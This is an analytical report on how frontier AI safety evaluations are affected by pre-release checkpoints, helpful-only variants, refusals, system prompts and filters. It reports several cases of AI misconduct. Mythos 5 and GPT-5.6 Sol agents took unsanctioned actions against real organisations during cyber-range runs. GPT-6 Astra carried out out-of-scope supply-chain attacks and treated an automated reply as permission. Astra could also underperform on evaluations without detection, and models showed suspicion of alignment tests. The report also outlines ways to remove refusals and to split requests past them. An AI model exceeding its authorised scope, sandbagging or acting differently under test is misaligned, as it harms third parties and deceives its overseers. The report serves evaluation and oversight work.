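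The table covers six models. The 2025 rows come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which relied partly on the companies' survey answers.

| Model | Weights that outsiders tested | Stated link to the released model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | A version labelled Preview 05-06 | The version label itself | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | An early snapshot (AISI) and a pre-deployment snapshot (Apollo) | Anthropic compared the outsiders' findings with its own on the snapshots and final versions | Future of Life Institute |
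| GPT-5, 2025 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Some testing on the launch candidates | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Versions that included a helpful-only or base model | xAI says it released the version used in the last round of safety tests | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals (AISI and CAISI) | OpenAI's word "representative" | OpenAI |
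| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Early checkpoints (AISI) | Anthropic's own tests on the final snapshot | Anthropic |

xAI makes the strongest claim, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody outside can check it. Anthropic's method for Sonnet 4.5 is more useful than it may look. The outsiders summarised their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own results on the snapshots and the final model. This can show that a problem found early is still there at launch, or that training has removed it. It cannot reveal a problem that appeared only after the outsiders had finished, unless Anthropic's own tests were looking for it.

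OpenAI does not define "representative" where it describes the access of AISI, CAISI and Apollo. The word could mean that the tested weights were identical to the released ones apart from some technical detail, or that OpenAI ran its tests on both checkpoints and found similar scores. Readers would learn a lot more from a definition that included a number, such as the largest difference between the two checkpoints on OpenAI's internal tests.

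When an evaluator compares models, the checkpoint used for each one matters. Apollo compared a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex. In 22.1% of GPT-5.5 samples, it found signs that the model suspected an alignment test, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Because all three figures come from pre-release versions, the comparison is reasonably fair, even if none of the figures holds exactly for the released models.

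When AISI tested Opus 5 for misalignment, it reran all its evaluations on the release checkpoints of the four older models but had only a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 5. A ranking of products based on these results would therefore compare four finished models with an unfinished one. The reruns show that retesting is practical when the evaluator has automated its tests and still has access to the model. AISI could have retested Opus 5 after launch without delaying the release.

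Evaluators sometimes get a second checkpoint days after the first. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. A second checkpoint lets evaluators see whether the model is changing, but it leaves less time to test each one. In one week, an evaluator may learn more from 20 attempts on one checkpoint than from 10 on each of two.

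### The o3 that OpenAI showed and the o3 it sold

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, an unreleased reasoning model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, measured it on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Most earlier AI systems had done poorly on these puzzles, so many commentators took the result as a major advance.

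When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and measured about 53% at the medium reasoning setting. The 23-point drop on 100 puzzles is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing than the preview ARC Prize had tested. The preview model had also trained on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model on any ARC-AGI data.

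The preview also did well on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI ran that test itself in December and announced a score of just over 25%. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April, the model scored about 10%. Epoch said the difference might be due to OpenAI using a stronger scaffold or more computing power, or to the problem sets, since OpenAI used an older set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, obtained under more modest conditions, that was close to Epoch's.

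For these reasons, the FrontierMath gap is weaker evidence of a change in the weights than the ARC-AGI gap is. On FrontierMath, the tester, the problems and probably the settings changed along with the model. On ARC-AGI, the same organisation gave both models puzzles from the same private set, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models differed. Even so, nobody can say how much of the 23-point ARC-AGI gap came from the weights and how much from the smaller computing budget.

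Both December scores were real results, but neither came from a system customers could buy. ARC Prize now lists the earlier system separately as "o3-preview" so that its score is no longer presented as o3's.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the Chatbot Arena

Meta's case involved a separate variant. On Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a rating for each model. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 for the model, enough for second place. Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which gave long, chatty answers with many emojis and was not included in the release.

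LMArena then added the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the votes and updated its leaderboard policies to support fair and reproducible evaluations.

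Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that a few large companies could test many private variants on the Arena before a release and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each rating has some random error, and the highest of 27 is likely to be one that chance pushed up. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 identical variants will on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model and got different scores. If the variants do differ, choosing among them also finds a better model, so the published score combines real improvement with luck.

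The study recommended that LMArena bar developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many private variants each developer can test. LMArena disputed some of the study's findings, saying that any developer could submit models and that it was not unfair for one company to submit more than others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. But LMArena did not deny that private testing took place, and choosing the best of several scores mathematically biases the result upward.

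In safety testing, developers have the opposite incentive. A developer that wants a model to look harmless could give evaluators several checkpoints and emphasise the one that scored lowest on dangerous capabilities. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this. Evaluators can guard against it by reporting every checkpoint they tested, if their agreements allow it.

Formal rules have dealt more with evaluators' access than with whether the tested weights are the ones released. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The summary includes no requirement that outsiders retest the final weights.

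### When an early result still informs

An early success is much stronger evidence about the released model than an early failure. If an early checkpoint breaks into a simulated network, the developer already has weights that can do it. More training usually adds to such skills and refusal training mostly hides them, so it is prudent to assume that the released model has them too, although scores can also fall, as o3's did. A model that fails 10 out of 10 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a later checkpoint may do better. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete "Cooling Tower", but the next one did so three times.

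A pre-release result is also more likely to hold for the shipped model when the safety margin is large. AISI measured how often Opus 5 would actively continue work in which it was already undermining safety research. The pre-release checkpoint did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, against 13.6% for Mythos 5. Late training would have had to increase the rate a hundredfold to erase the difference. In a separate measure, Opus 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 9.4%. That order could reverse if late training made Opus 5 slightly less likely to refuse, so the early result is weak evidence of which product refuses more.

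The developers' reply is most convincing where the tested component does not depend on the checkpoint. Three outside teams attacked the safeguards of an earlier Opus 5 snapshot, and one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours on it. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots" and that it was confident the results represented the final model. This makes sense for the classifiers, which are separate models and can stay the same while the main model changes, but less so for the main model's own refusals. A more capable snapshot can also do more with whatever gets past the classifiers. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the same attacks on both snapshots, which would have shown whether the results carried over.

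Anthropic does check some other risks across snapshots. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming). The company sampled 1,000 test transcripts from a mix of models that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one. A mixed sample can show that sandbagging is rare overall, but Anthropic would need to report a rate for each snapshot to show whether it became more common late in training.

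An evaluator can retest the final checkpoint without repeating the whole evaluation. Suppose it runs 100 short tasks once on the early checkpoint and once on the final one, and six results change. Only those six matter for the comparison. If three go from failure to success and three the other way, the evaluator has no sign of a shift. If all six go from failure to success, the evaluator has good reason to repeat the longer tests, because six changes would all go in the same direction by chance only 1 time in 32. Using the same tasks on both checkpoints removes much of the noise that makes the Mythos Preview comparison so uncertain. The developer would need to keep both checkpoints available for a few days.

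A late change can also be large enough that the developer gives the model a new version number, and evaluators may then have no results from an early checkpoint to apply to the released model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had tested Mythos 5 in June. In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, the new model matched or exceeded the old one, so AISI's capability scores for Mythos 5 can serve as a rough minimum for Mythos 5.1. AISI's results from attacking the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, apply less well to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic changed the classifiers to permit searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had blocked.

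## What does a score describe when refusals or filters are removed?

AISI's capability scores stay valid for longer than its safeguard results because the two kinds of test measure different things, and one model name can refer to three such things.

The shipped model has both refusal training and safety classifiers. Filters-off access removes only the classifiers, so the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. A helpful-only variant has different weights. METR's "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol may have been such a variant.

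| Object | Weights | Protections still in place | Question a tester can answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped model | Released | Refusal training and classifiers | What does a user get? |
| Filters-off model | Released, or a pre-release checkpoint | Refusal training | What does the model attempt unprompted? |
| Helpful-only variant | Different | Ideally none | What could an attacker get if the safeguards failed? |

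*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates what a model can enable someone to do from whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. A model can be dangerous without being disobedient, and vice versa. OpenAI plans its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra around a similar distinction between malicious use and unauthorised action by the model itself. Evaluators can use a helpful-only variant to study malicious use but not unauthorised action, because training a model to comply could also change what it does on its own.

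A model with its filters off can still refuse most malicious requests, though news reports often describe it as having no safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar test, described in the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious cyber requests ten times each in Claude Code, its coding agent, without the extra safeguards that may apply in deployment. Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. That figure reflects refusal training and the Claude Code system prompt, and the shipped product may block more.

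Comparisons can also mix models tested with safeguards and models tested without them. On a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material that agents read, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public endpoints, which might have had some. If more attacks fail against another company's model, readers can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped them.

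### Refusal or inability

Testers ask for a helpful-only variant because most scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer. The clearest case is gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tested it on long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Human experts score roughly 20% on these questions. The release version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and added biology practice, the model scored above the experts. Anyone who saw only the first result could have concluded that gpt-oss knew nothing about the subject.

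A measured score has two parts:

measured score = *a* × *s*

An evaluator can't recover a model's ability by leaving out its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 30% on the full set, or 50% on the questions it attempted. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70%. The 40 it refused are probably the most dangerous questions, and so the ones the evaluator most wants answered.

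Some tests don't need a model variant with refusals removed. Gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks, and o3 refused 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues used the production version of o3 for comparison. For biology questions, they used a helpful-only version. An evaluator can decide which version to use by counting refusals in a small trial run before asking the developer for a different one.

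### Making a helpful-only variant

A model may refuse requests even without refusal training. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that small open models that had only been pretrained to predict text could already refuse. The text a model learns from contains many examples of people declining to help. Developers also don't always have a version from before refusal training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that a company may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case it has to build a helpful-only model specially.

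Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished gpt-oss and added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can remove its refusals themselves. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* provides two methods for open models. One fine-tunes the model on examples of compliant answers to override its refusals. The other suppresses the activations associated with refusal, without training on new answers. The toolkit then measures accuracy, refusals and writing quality, which may drop when refusals are removed. Evaluators of closed models depend on the developer to remove refusals, and they seldom learn which method it used.

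Even a single document can define "helpful-only" in different ways. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic first describes its helpful-only version as having no safeguards. For the biology tests, it describes a version with harmlessness safeguards removed, and for a test of political manipulation, a variant with "reduced harmlessness training". All three descriptions may refer to the same weights. But a model with reduced harmlessness training might still refuse sometimes, and its score would then understate what it can do.

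Anthropic's search for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 also covered a helpful-only snapshot, according to the passage thezvi quotes. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. An evaluator can repeat that check with a variant's transcripts, but not with its scores alone.

Training a model to comply with everything can also change more than its refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, from a research programme linked to Anthropic, found unwanted side effects and ways to reduce them, such as adding questions about the model's character to the training. These side effects are a good reason not to use a helpful-only variant to predict what the released model will do of its own accord. A developer that has rewarded a variant for obeying harmful requests also learns little about the released model when the variant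 obeys them.

### A test of influence campaigns

The Opus 5 card shows how to use both kinds of weights on one test. Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert social media campaign with little human help. In a simulation of several platforms, the model could open accounts, post and track its results over a campaign of several weeks, while the platforms imposed bans and rate limits. The operator's goal was to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other.

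Anthropic tested helpful-only variants of four models. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32 points, at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only variant of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

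The fully trained versions of all four models refused to take part, and Anthropic reported these refusals along with the scores. The scores showed that the newer model was better at the work, although Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would have looked identical from their refusals alone. Without the refusals, readers might have thought that customers could buy a propaganda agent.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation and would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. That may be right, but the scores aren't enough to establish it. The best median is 81% of the available points, and Anthropic doesn't specify what score would be enough. The gaps between models are also small for eight runs each. Opus 5 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 in one scenario and half a point lower in the other, and Anthropic reasonably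 calls these results comparable.

The refusals also don't show how the shipped model would respond to a cleverer operator. Anthropic notes that both scenarios clearly violate its rules, so the model had an easy decision. An operator who split the campaign into ordinary marketing tasks might get more help. A commentary from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that capability sets the upper limit of the threat and that, within that limit, the most important factor is what the model will agree to do, for whom and on what pretext. Anthropic's test measured the limit and the response to an undisguised request. Safeguard tests try to measure how much help an attacker gets by disguising the request, which falls between the two.

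### What models attempt with the filters off

AISI normally tests cyber capability with the developers' classifiers disabled. In July 2026, it also learned about propensity from a test designed to measure capability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber ranges so that AISI could compare a new range with an existing one. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and did not specifically tell them to keep their activity off it.

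In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
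| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the runs were not independent, and a standard significance test would overstate the difference between the two models. AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain the result. AISI wrote that it couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, and that the tested configurations were not commercially available.

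AISI then studied this kind of behaviour deliberately, in a test published on 28 September. It measured how often a pre-release GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, when that software was outside the scope of the exercise. The cyber classifiers were again off, but this time the test ran in a full simulation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task.

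Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest sample that gives both nonzero percentages is 48 runs per model, with 14 and 3 completed attacks. With that sample, a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if both had the same true rate (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006). Zero attacks in 48 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% for GPT-5.5.

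AISI also rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so a tester who counted requests for permission as good behaviour would have ranked Astra above them.

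Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5 could have scored zero partly because it was less able to finish one. Willingness probably explains some of the difference too, since AISI reports that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models. OpenAI, however, wrote that its alignment evaluations overall showed Astra to be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average across many tests and still get worse in one difficult situation. AISI had chosen a situation that resembled earlier incidents and started the model from a record of failure.

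AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. That could have made it more cautious, as o3 was in Apollo's experiment when its reasoning mentioned a test. It could also have made Astra bolder, since an attack on an invented target hurts nobody, and Astra did justify some attacks by claiming that they weren't dangerous. Based partly on earlier incidents, AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

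AISI also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and that developers may need sandboxing and monitoring as well. The 29.2% is therefore a poor guide to what a customer with ordinary access will encounter. It is more relevant where people run the model with fewer filters, such as on the developer's own research systems and in the evaluators' laboratories.

### Is a helpful-only score an upper bound?

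For their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the product or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A tester whose model never refuses has an advantage over any attacker who has to get past refusals, so if the tester can't get the model to do something dangerous, the attacker probably can't either.

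Testing a variant without refusals measures the released model's underlying dangerous capabilities only if the variant is as skilled as the released model. The usual check is to run both on harmless tasks that neither refuses. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a model without mitigations should do at least as well on these tasks as the released one. If it does worse, removing the refusals has probably damaged it, making its dangerous-capability score too low by an unknown amount. Similar GPQA scores suggest that the variant has kept its knowledge, but they don't show that it can still complete a long agent task.

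The tester also has to bring out what the model can do, which Anthropic calls "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". To estimate Opus 5's ceiling on biology tests, Anthropic ran the helpful-only version and several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. This is cautious, but the highest scores on different tests may come from different weights, so together they may not describe any single model. Picking the highest score also picks up some luck, as with Meta's many variants on Chatbot Arena, though here the luck makes the model look more dangerous.

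A high score on short tests may not carry over to long tasks. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target and not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model partly on this evidence. There were only three runs, so chance may have affected the result, but the comparison still shows why short tests may rank two models in the wrong order.

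Models may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, because a model that never declines a task can still do it badly on purpose.

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI considers these results a measure of the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI said better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

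The range was easier than many real targets in some ways. It had no security staff responding to the attack, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The scores are a minimum for what the models can do on this range, but they may overstate what the models could do against a well-defended company.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released product had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI doesn't dispute that the public version has such safeguards, but its finding is about the capabilities those safeguards have to block.

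### Training the model further

With open weights, an attacker can do more than remove refusals. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI argues that tests of such models should reflect how people could modify them after release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then did the training that such an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own methods.

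For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. A variant that only stopped refusing would therefore have scored lower on some of them. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat the helpful-only o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the other internal tests. The two were about equal on tests run with SecureBio.

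For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its results on professional-level puzzles improved slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful examples and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They attributed most failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which brief training on hacking puzzles didn't fix.

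Whether further training raises a model's maximum performance therefore seems to depend on what limits it. Training quickly fixed refusals and lack of practice with a tool, but not weakness on long tasks, at least for this model and this amount of training. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and small training sets, so a better-equipped attacker might achieve more. Evaluators also can't infer much from this result about today's far stronger agents, whose weaknesses may be different.

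An attacker usually can't train a closed model's weights, unless the developer sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. The helpful-only score is then a better guide to the worst case.

### A bound that is good enough

Developers can reply that they only need to know whether a model is on the safe side of a threshold, and that a rough bound with a comfortable margin can settle this without finding the true maximum. OpenAI used the gpt-oss study this way. The tuned model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level, and the comparison contributed to the decision to release the weights.

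Some of the study's biases were also conservative. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give o3 or the rival open models, so they probably overstated its relative capability. When o3 still came out ahead, they could be fairly confident that o3 was more capable.

This reasoning supports a comparison with o3 better than a conclusion about the threshold itself. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, being weaker than o3 would be weak evidence that a model falls below the threshold. o3's margin below the threshold may have been narrow in biology, where OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and the researchers called their results noisy.

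A developer can make the bound matter less by adding the protections anyway. Anthropic says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It treats the model as if it could, and argues that finding the exact threshold matters less once the protections are in place. That is a sensible response to uncertainty about capability, but the decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, which a helpful-only score cannot measure.

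An upper bound on a model's capability matters when the model fails a test and someone wants to call it safe, but not when it scores high. Twelve successes in 12 attempts on the Zero Energy range imply a true success rate of at least 78% (at 95% confidence, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), and any capability AISI failed to elicit would only strengthen the case for precautions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on that range, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, broke it.

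## How do system prompts and safety filters change a score?

A score measured with the protections on depends partly on the system prompt and the safety classifiers, or filters. Developers sometimes test a model with only one of these, so a score labelled with the product's name may leave out part of the product.

### The same model with and without a prompt

Anthropic tests how its models handle harmful requests in two configurations: on the API without a system prompt, and with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer app, claude.ai. That prompt includes safety instructions. The production filters are off in both configurations, so the comparison mostly isolates the prompt's effect. For Claude Opus 5, the comparison also reflects a difference in reasoning, because the API score combines runs with reasoning on and off, while claude.ai offers the model only with reasoning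 on.

In the single-turn test, Anthropic sends one harmful request at a time, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and counts the answers that don't help with the harm. It also sends a matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check for needless refusals. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user, following a script written by Anthropic's policy experts, and Opus 5 passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

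| Test of Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn: harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Single-turn: refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Multi-turn: suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Multi-turn: child safety | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Multi-turn: election integrity | 91% (± 4) | 91% (± 5) |

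With the system prompt, harmful answers in the single-turn test fell 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%. Needless refusals rose fivefold but stayed below 1 in 200. The prompt made much more difference in long conversations about self-harm and child safety, and none in long conversations about elections.

The self-harm result probably reflects instructions written to fix known problems. Anthropic's reviewers had found that the bare model's replies to people in distress were too long and sometimes too detailed. Before the release, Anthropic added instructions to keep such replies short where appropriate, avoid naming methods and leave diagnosis to professionals. If the people who wrote these instructions used the same conversations that produced the score, the improvement may be smaller in new conversations.

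Claude Fable 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it always reasons, both on the API and in the app. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt raised its share of harmless answers from 94.67% to 99.53%. On the API, Fable 5.1 ranked last of five Claude models, 1.7 points behind Opus 5. On claude.ai, it nearly tied with Fable 5 for first and was a point ahead of Opus 5. Both gaps with Opus 5 exceed the margins of error, so which of those two models is safer depends on where a person uses it.

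Fable 5.1's low API score is partly due to how Anthropic graded the answers. Most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the request and then give practical advice on reducing harm. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict and counted many of these answers as failures because they contained procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

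A score can also depend on which version of the system prompt was in use. Fable 5 scored 98.51% on claude.ai in Anthropic's July results and 99.54% in September, while its API score stayed at 96.94%. A revised prompt is a plausible explanation. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of the evaluation, but an update to the questions or the grading would probably have changed the API score as well. The Opus 5 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates from 9 November, more than three months after the July tests, so an outsider who copies it into a test script will not reproduce the configuration behind the July scores.

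Neither column describes an app that another company builds on the API, because that company writes its own prompt. Anthropic encourages such companies to add similar safeguards where children or people in distress may use the app. If a company adds none, the API column is the better guide to its app.

Prompts can also affect capability scores. On FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, Opus 5 did worse at its highest reasoning settings because it changed more code than the task required. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the task, the model recovered on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic published the score without the instruction, which keeps the test the same for every model but understates what a customer could get by adding it.

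### Scoring a blocked answer

A tester can grade a model's own refusal, but if an answer is blocked or cut off, the tester has no complete answer to grade and has to choose a scoring rule. Let *b* be the share of tasks that the filter blocks and *p* the share of the remaining tasks that the model solves.

| Rule for blocked tasks | Reported score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | (1 − *b*)*p* | What a customer of the filtered product gets |
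| Exclude | *p* | Success on the tasks the filter allows |
| Retry, up to *k* attempts in all | (1 − *b*ᵏ)*p*, if each block is an independent accident | What a persistent customer gets |

Suppose a safety filter blocks Model X on 30 of 100 tasks, and X solves 56 of the other 70. If the tester counts the blocked tasks as failures, X scores 56% and ranks below Model Y, which has no filter and solves 65 of the 100. If the tester excludes the blocked tasks from X's score, X scores 80% and ranks above Y.

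Excluding the blocked tasks from X's score alone makes the comparison unfair, though. Suppose Y solved 60 of the 70 tasks that X's filter allowed and only 5 of the other 30. On the 70 shared tasks, Y leads 86% to 80%. X looked better only because the filter removed the hardest tasks from its test. With the filter off, X would need to solve at least 10 of the 30 blocked tasks to beat Y.

Even a filter that blocked tasks at random could reverse a ranking. If X would solve 80% of tasks and Y 65%, X scores below Y once the filter blocks more than 1 − 0.65/0.80, or about 19%, of X's tasks.

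Real filters flag calls in clusters rather than at random. Anthropic ran FrontierBench, a set of 74 science and engineering tasks, five times per task on several models. Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of its API calls, all of them within 26% of the attempts. If each call had a separate 42% chance of being flagged, even an attempt of only five calls would avoid a flag just 7% of the time (0.58⁵ ≈ 0.07), but 74% of attempts had no flagged calls. The filters were therefore responding to particular tasks, or to something that stayed in the conversation and that they screened again with every call. Either way, retrying the same request would seldom have helped.

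The benchmark also triggered the filters far more often than ordinary use does. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of a benchmark that gets blocked can overstate how often an ordinary user runs into the filters, though biologists and security engineers run into them more often than the average user.

### When only one model has a filter

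FrontierBench also shows how a filter can affect a close ranking. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never triggered a filter, scored 37.5%. In the 26% of attempts that Fable 5's filters interrupted, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the flagged requests. Fable 5 would have matched Sol by scoring about 15 points higher on those attempts without the filters (3.8 / 0.26 ≈ 14.6). That is plausible, because it beat Opus 4.8 by 15 points on the whole benchmark even with the filters on.

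The effect is much larger in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, a model tries to turn known browser crashes into working attacks. With filters off, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of 250 attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic publishes no cyber capability scores for it because its filters fired consistently across all the cyber tests and left it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If that holds for the Firefox test, Fable 5.1 would score about 44 points below unfiltered Opus 5, even though Mythos 5.1 scored about 46 points above it. This comparison would also be unfair, since the public version of Opus 5 has cyber filters too.

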